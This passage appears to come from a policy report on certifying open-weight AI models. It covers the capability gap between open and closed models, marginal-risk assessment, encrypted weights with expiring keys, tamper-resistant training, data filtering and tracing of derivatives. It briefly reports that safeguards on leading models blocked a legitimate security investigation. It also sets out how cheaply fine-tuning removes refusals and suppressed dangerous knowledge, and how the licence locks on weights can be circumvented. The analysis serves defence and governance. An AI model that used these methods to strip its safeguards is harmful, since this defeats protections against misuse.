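| Epoch AI, general ability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | May 2026 | About 4 months |
| AISI, cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
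| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found a narrower gap than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. For example, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from four months earlier on a set of 70 tasks, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Epoch AI's later figure does not necessarily mean that the gap has widened again, because the two organisations use different tests.

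Suppose an assessor approves an open-weight model on 1 January 2027 and issues a certificate for four years, the longest period the EU allows for biometric systems. The model is the best open-weight model for cybersecurity on that day and trails the closed ones by six and a half months, the middle of Epoch AI's estimate. If the gap stays the same, the comparison changes like this:

| Date | Best open-weight models match closed models from | Position of the certified model |
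|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Mid-June 2026 | Best open-weight model |
| Mid-July 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Six and a half months behind the best open-weight models |
| 1 January 2028 | Mid-June 2027 | One year behind them |
| 1 January 2031 (certificate expires) | Mid-June 2030 | Four years behind them |

By mid-July 2027, anyone could download a model as capable as the best closed model was on the day of approval. If the gap were four months, this would happen by 1 May. The certificate would expire in 2031, more than three years after the comparison behind it went out of date.

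Suppose that in March 2027 another company trains the certified model further and doubles its success at producing working attacks, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.2's base. If no other open-weight model is that good yet, the marginal risk would rise sharply in March and fall over the following months as competitors caught up. A review in 2031 would miss this rise, and even a review in March would come after the weights were public.

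The assessor therefore has to allow for such improvements before approving the release, for example by stating the assumptions behind the approval. Zhang proposes describing the expected attacker by technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. For gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed a budget in the millions of dollars. If the cost of the same training fell to $50,000, many more people could afford it, and assessors of later models would know not to treat such an attack as rare.

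Real progress has been about as fast as in the example. OpenAI reassured the public that even a maliciously trained gpt-oss remained below o3 overall. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and o3 scores 147.3. The open-weight model Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, less than six months after gpt-oss was released. These scores are uncertain by several points either way, and general ability is not the same as danger. Even so, anyone could by then download a model roughly as capable as o3.

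### Small marginal risks and the cost of strict gates

A strict assessment may seem hardly worth the trouble if new models overtake each release so quickly. Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that assessors should judge an open-weight model by its marginal risk rather than by everything harmful it can do. A model that explains how to write a phishing email adds almost nothing if search engines and existing models already explain it. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), experts broadly agreed on this approach.

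Refusing a release with a small marginal risk can do more harm than good. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach by OpenAI's models in 2026 because the safeguards on leading American models had blocked its requests, as Axios reported. An assessor who had refused GLM-5.2 because it complied with hacking requests would have denied Hugging Face a tool it needed. Z.AI says that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, in software including the Linux kernel.

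A refusal may also achieve little if a competitor publishes an equally capable model a few months later. The delay has some value because software makers can use it to fix flaws, but researchers and small companies go without the model in the meantime.

For these reasons, strict release requirements make sense only for models near the frontier. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of openness that would restrict access only where there is a credible threat of misuse. Most models on Hugging Face would never need a detailed assessment.

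At the frontier, though, comparing each new model only with earlier ones can allow large increases in risk through a series of small steps. Suppose assessors approve any model that is no more than 5% riskier than the riskiest model already public. If ten developers in turn release models that are each exactly 5% riskier than the last, every model passes, but the tenth is 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, times as risky as the riskiest model public at the start. The assessors might have refused that 63% increase if one developer had proposed it all at once.

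Wallace and colleagues warned about this in their own study, even though the marginal comparison favoured OpenAI's release. Epoch AI's scores show how small steps add up. Between May 2025 and April 2026, five Chinese open-weight models scored progressively higher: DeepSeek R1-0528 at 142.2, Qwen3 Thinking at 145.8, DeepSeek-V3.2 at 146.5, Kimi K2.5 at 148.2 and Kimi K2.6 at 151.6. No step was larger than four points, but together they added 9.4 points, more than the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

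Marginal comparisons also depend on the quality of earlier assessments. If a developer publishes a dangerous model without testing it properly, that model becomes part of the baseline, and the next developer can truthfully say its own adds little. Paskov and colleagues' findings suggest that the current baseline includes many models that nobody tested well enough.

Assessors can avoid most of this problem by using a fixed limit as well as the marginal comparison. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss by checking that the altered model stayed below "High" capability and then comparing it with other open-weight models. Under such a limit, a model that gives novices meaningful help with a biological weapon would fail even if it were only slightly better than its predecessor. Tse and colleagues also recommend that developers periodically review whether the accumulated increase in risk calls for a different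 threshold.

Once one developer has published a model above a fixed limit, refusing the next equally capable model prevents little harm and penalises a developer that agreed to an assessment. Assessment before release therefore matters most for the first open-weight model to reach a dangerous ability. Assessors will probably have some warning of that model, because closed models reach the same level in cybersecurity four to seven months earlier, on recent estimates.

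## Technical attempts to keep control of published weights

Assessors of open-weight models have to assume that the developer will lose control of the weights on release. Some researchers are trying to change that by developing files that run only with permission, models that resist harmful retraining, and ways to recognise a model's copies and derivatives. Only the first could retire a model on a set date, and it is the hardest of the three to achieve.

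### Why a date inside the model does not work

A developer could publish a model with a program that checks the date and refuses to start once the certificate has expired. But the user controls the computer and can set back its clock or delete the check. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) describes a stronger version, in which the program answers a request only if the model's owner has digitally signed a permission for that request. Forging the signature is practically impossible, but someone who has the files can remove the part that checks it.

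Training the model to refuse requests after a certain date would not work either. A model has no clock, so it can use the date only if someone includes it in the input. Fine-tuning could also remove this refusal as easily as any other.

Cheng and colleagues propose mixing a permission check so thoroughly into the model's calculations that removing it would ruin the model. The user would send the owner a coded summary of each request, receive a permission that worked only for that request, and enter both into the model. Without the permission, the answers would be much worse. The owner could retire the model by issuing no permissions after the expiry date.

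They prove that this is possible if a very strong method of scrambling programs, called indistinguishability obfuscation, works for AI models. They expect a full version to take years of research. They also prove that no such scheme can be perfectly secure, because a user with enough permissions can collect the model's answers and train an imitation on them. In their simplified setting, the number of answers *N* is sufficient if

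*N* ≥ *C* (*d* + log(1/*δ*)) / *ε*².

Here *d* measures how complex the model could be, *ε* is the error the imitator will accept, *δ* is the chance of missing that target, and *C* is a constant. Halving the accepted error requires four times as many answers. The formula gives no practical estimate for a large language model, but it shows a weakness in any expiry date. A user with a four-year licence has four years to collect answers and can keep using the resulting imitation after the licence ends.

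### Weights that only approved chips can decrypt

A more practical approach is to keep the secret in hardware. The developer publishes encrypted weights, which are useless without a key, and only approved chips can obtain the key. *Tessera* (2026), a design for AI chips in users' own devices, shows the steps:

1. The manufacturer gives each device two matching keys. It puts the public one in the device's certificate and burns the private one into the chip, where ordinary software cannot read it.
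2. The developer encrypts the weights with a random key made for that model.
3. The developer locks the model's key so that only a particular device and an approved application can use it.
4. A protected part of the chip, called a secure enclave, unlocks the key. The chip then decrypts the weights on their way from memory to the AI processor, and the rest of the computer cannot read them.

A developer could add an expiry date by issuing keys that last a month and refusing to renew them after the certificate expires. The chip would have to delete old keys on time and use a clock that the device's owner could not change.

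Some data-centre chips, including Nvidia's H100, also have enclaves. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that a remote user can verify that an enclave comes from a genuine manufacturer and is running the expected code. Google DeepMind discusses enclaves as protection against people who break into servers, but a licence server could do the same verification before releasing a key.

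Model size need not be an obstacle, since gpt-oss-120b fits on one H100. But no developer appears to have published a leading model this way, so nobody has demonstrated the idea at that scale. In August 2026, *Separating Intelligence from Inference* still called it novel to tie licensed weights to one device using secure hardware.

Everyone involved has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which could keep copies of the private keys or lose them to a hacker. The certifier has to trust the company running the licence server to stop renewing keys on time, and users have to trust it not to stop early. If that company went bankrupt and its server went offline, every copy of the model would stop working, even if the certificate had three years left.

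The lock also has to hold on every device. If 100,000 devices run the model, and each independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving up the readable weights, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%. An employee could also leak the original, as someone leaked LLaMA. Once one unprotected copy is online, anyone can run it on ordinary hardware without contacting the licence server. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) likewise notes that secure hardware protects the place where a model runs, but not a model that has left it.

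*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) has the more modest aim of making unauthorised use inconvenient rather than impossible. Its methods make a model depend on features of a particular chip, such as how long the chip takes to do arithmetic, or make the model work badly when someone compresses it.

A model with encrypted weights is not really open-weight, because anyone can download the file but only the developer can read, study or freely change the weights. Cheng and colleagues call their version "open-access" and compare it to compiled software, which people can run without seeing how it works. Users could keep their data on their own machines, but they would still need the provider's permission to run the model, as they do with a hosted one. Expiry works on such a model because the developer has not published usable weights.

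### Making harmful retraining harder

Other researchers leave the weights readable and try to limit what people can retrain the model to do. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make its removal difficult and expensive.

One method is to train the model against simulated attacks. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 and suppressed its knowledge of a dangerous subject, such as biological weapons. In each of 750 subsequent training rounds, they simulated short fine-tuning attacks and adjusted the original weights to make such attacks less successful, while trying to preserve the model's other knowledge.

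The test used multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons, where guessing gives a score of 25%. The unprotected model scored 70.5%. The protected model scored 28.1%, rising to 35.2% on average after 26 fine-tuning attacks. A model protected by a simpler method of suppressing knowledge scored 31.2% before the attacks and 64.9% after them. However, across three dangerous subjects, the protection reduced accuracy on other topics by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It also did little to make refusals survive fine-tuning, after which 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

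Even these results were too optimistic. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They could often recover most of what the safeguards had suppressed by repeating the original tests a few times or changing small details. The knowledge was apparently still in the model but harder to reach. They also criticised the use of averages, since an attacker needs only one successful attempt.

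Qi and colleagues recommend narrower claims, like the burglary ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A certificate for a model could state how much fine-tuning the testers tried, what data they used and how often they repeated each attack. That would be more useful to a buyer than the word "tamper-resistant".

#### Filtering the training data

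A developer can also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They removed documents related to biological threats. A program searched each document for terms on a list and sent any document containing at least two to a small AI model, which judged whether to keep it. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. A stricter version skipped the AI model and discarded every flagged document, 8 to 9% of the total.

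The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods could resist. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which can weaken a model's refusals, did not restore the missing knowledge.

But 10,000 steps are cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack would take about ten hours on an H200, a data-centre chip, and cost roughly $50. This assumes that the attacker already has suitable data, which may cost more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the texts and test questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce. An amateur would struggle to pay for that, but would not need to if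 someone else published the data or a retrained model.

Filtering also does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a web search. It seems to work best for whole fields of technical knowledge and poorly for general behaviour such as toxic language. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering OpenAI tried on gpt-oss was ineffective. They also say it is still unclear whether filtering can remove knowledge of hacking without damaging the closely related skills needed for defence. Filtering is therefore least proven against hacking, which is one of the dangers that most concern developers and was the reason Z.AI delayed GLM-5.3.

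#### The evidence in 2026

Newer results are mixed. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. The filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but barely affected other tasks. Fine-tuning on the missing data then restored almost all of the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing time, though larger models cost more to restore.

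In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the medical texts they had filtered out. They then measured how much medical text the model would need to match an unfiltered one. For a model with about a billion parameters, filtering alone raised this to 0.10 million tokens, and adding suppression raised it to 2.09 million, about 20 times as much. Filtering out individual words instead of whole documents, as in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), only doubled the amount.

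The advantage of suppression grew with model size, from three times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. This is encouraging, but 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the text used to train the largest model. The trend also may not continue in a model the size of gpt-oss-120b, which has over 100 times as many parameters.

Efforts to stop people from removing a model's refusals have been less successful. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For every model, at least one kind of tampering removed much of the protection and left most of the model's general ability intact. Developers have started to use some of these defences anyway, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists their real-world effectiveness as a key gap in the evidence.

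### Recognising copies and derivatives

Checksums identify only exact copies, so a regulator with a list of lapsed models would need other ways to find their derivatives.

A developer can add a watermark, a hidden sign of where a model or its output came from. For example, it might train the model to give a secret answer to an unusual question, then put that question to any service it suspects of using the model. The first practical version of Cheng and colleagues' proposed scheme relies on such marks, along with financial penalties for unauthorised use. They call this "next-day security" because it catches unauthorised users afterwards rather than stopping them. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning or editing a model can remove labels built into its weights. A watermark also has to be added before release, so it cannot help with models that are already public.

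Other methods need no preparation. Fine-tuning usually leaves a model's weights similar to its parent's, and software can detect the resemblance. *modelDNA* (2026) describes a tool that reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model and compares them with known base models. A full model with 7 billion parameters is 15 gigabytes. The tool gives a probability for its answer, and gives no answer if the evidence is weak. For one merged model, it estimated each parent's share to within about one percentage point. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) uses different patterns in the weights to distinguish close relatives, such as models from the same series.

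These tools need access to the weights, but a regulator may only be able to query a model that a company runs on its own server. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) covers this situation and assumes that the investigator has full access to the original model but can only query the suspect. A regulator would have that access for any open-weight model, because it could download the original. *Stemma* (2026) tests a method of this kind on models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, including fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions. It also covers models trained on another model's answers, which may share none of that model's weights.

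A hub could use the weight-based tools to screen every model it stores. At 200 megabytes per model, checking two million models would require reading about 400 terabytes, which seems manageable for a company that already has the files. Wrong flags would be a bigger problem. Suppose 10,000 of those models descend from a lapsed one, and the tools find 95% of them but wrongly flag 0.1% of the others. The tools would flag 9,500 derivatives and about 1,990 unrelated models, so roughly one flag in six would be wrong. Developers would need a way to appeal before the hub removed anything.

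A correct match proves that one model descends from another but doesn't prove that it is faulty, although faults do often pass from a model to its derivatives. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites research showing that malicious prompts developed against a base model work better on its derivatives than prompts developed against unrelated models. If a certifier withdrew a base model's certificate because of such a weakness, its derivatives would be worth checking. An authority in the EU could also use these methods to find other certified systems that contain the same model.

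### What each method would do on the expiry date

Suppose a model's certificate ends on 31 January 2032 and nobody renews it. The methods would have very different effects the next day:

| Method | Effect on 1 February 2032 | Copies it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights with expiring keys | The model stops on approved devices once their keys run out | Any unencrypted copy |
| Data filtering or tamper-resistant training | None | All copies keep running, with whatever protection they still have |
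| Watermarks and tracing | None, unless a hub or authority acts on the list | Private copies, and derivatives the tools fail to recognise |

Data filtering and tamper-resistant training are more useful to the assessor who approves the release. If restoring a dangerous ability takes expensive data and skilled work, the approval is likely to stay sound for longer than if anyone can do it in an afternoon. How much longer depends on the price of computing and on whether suitable data becomes public, and neither is tied to the certificate's expiry date. An assessor should record the cost of the strongest attack it tried and treat the publication of a good retraining dataset as a reason to review the approval.
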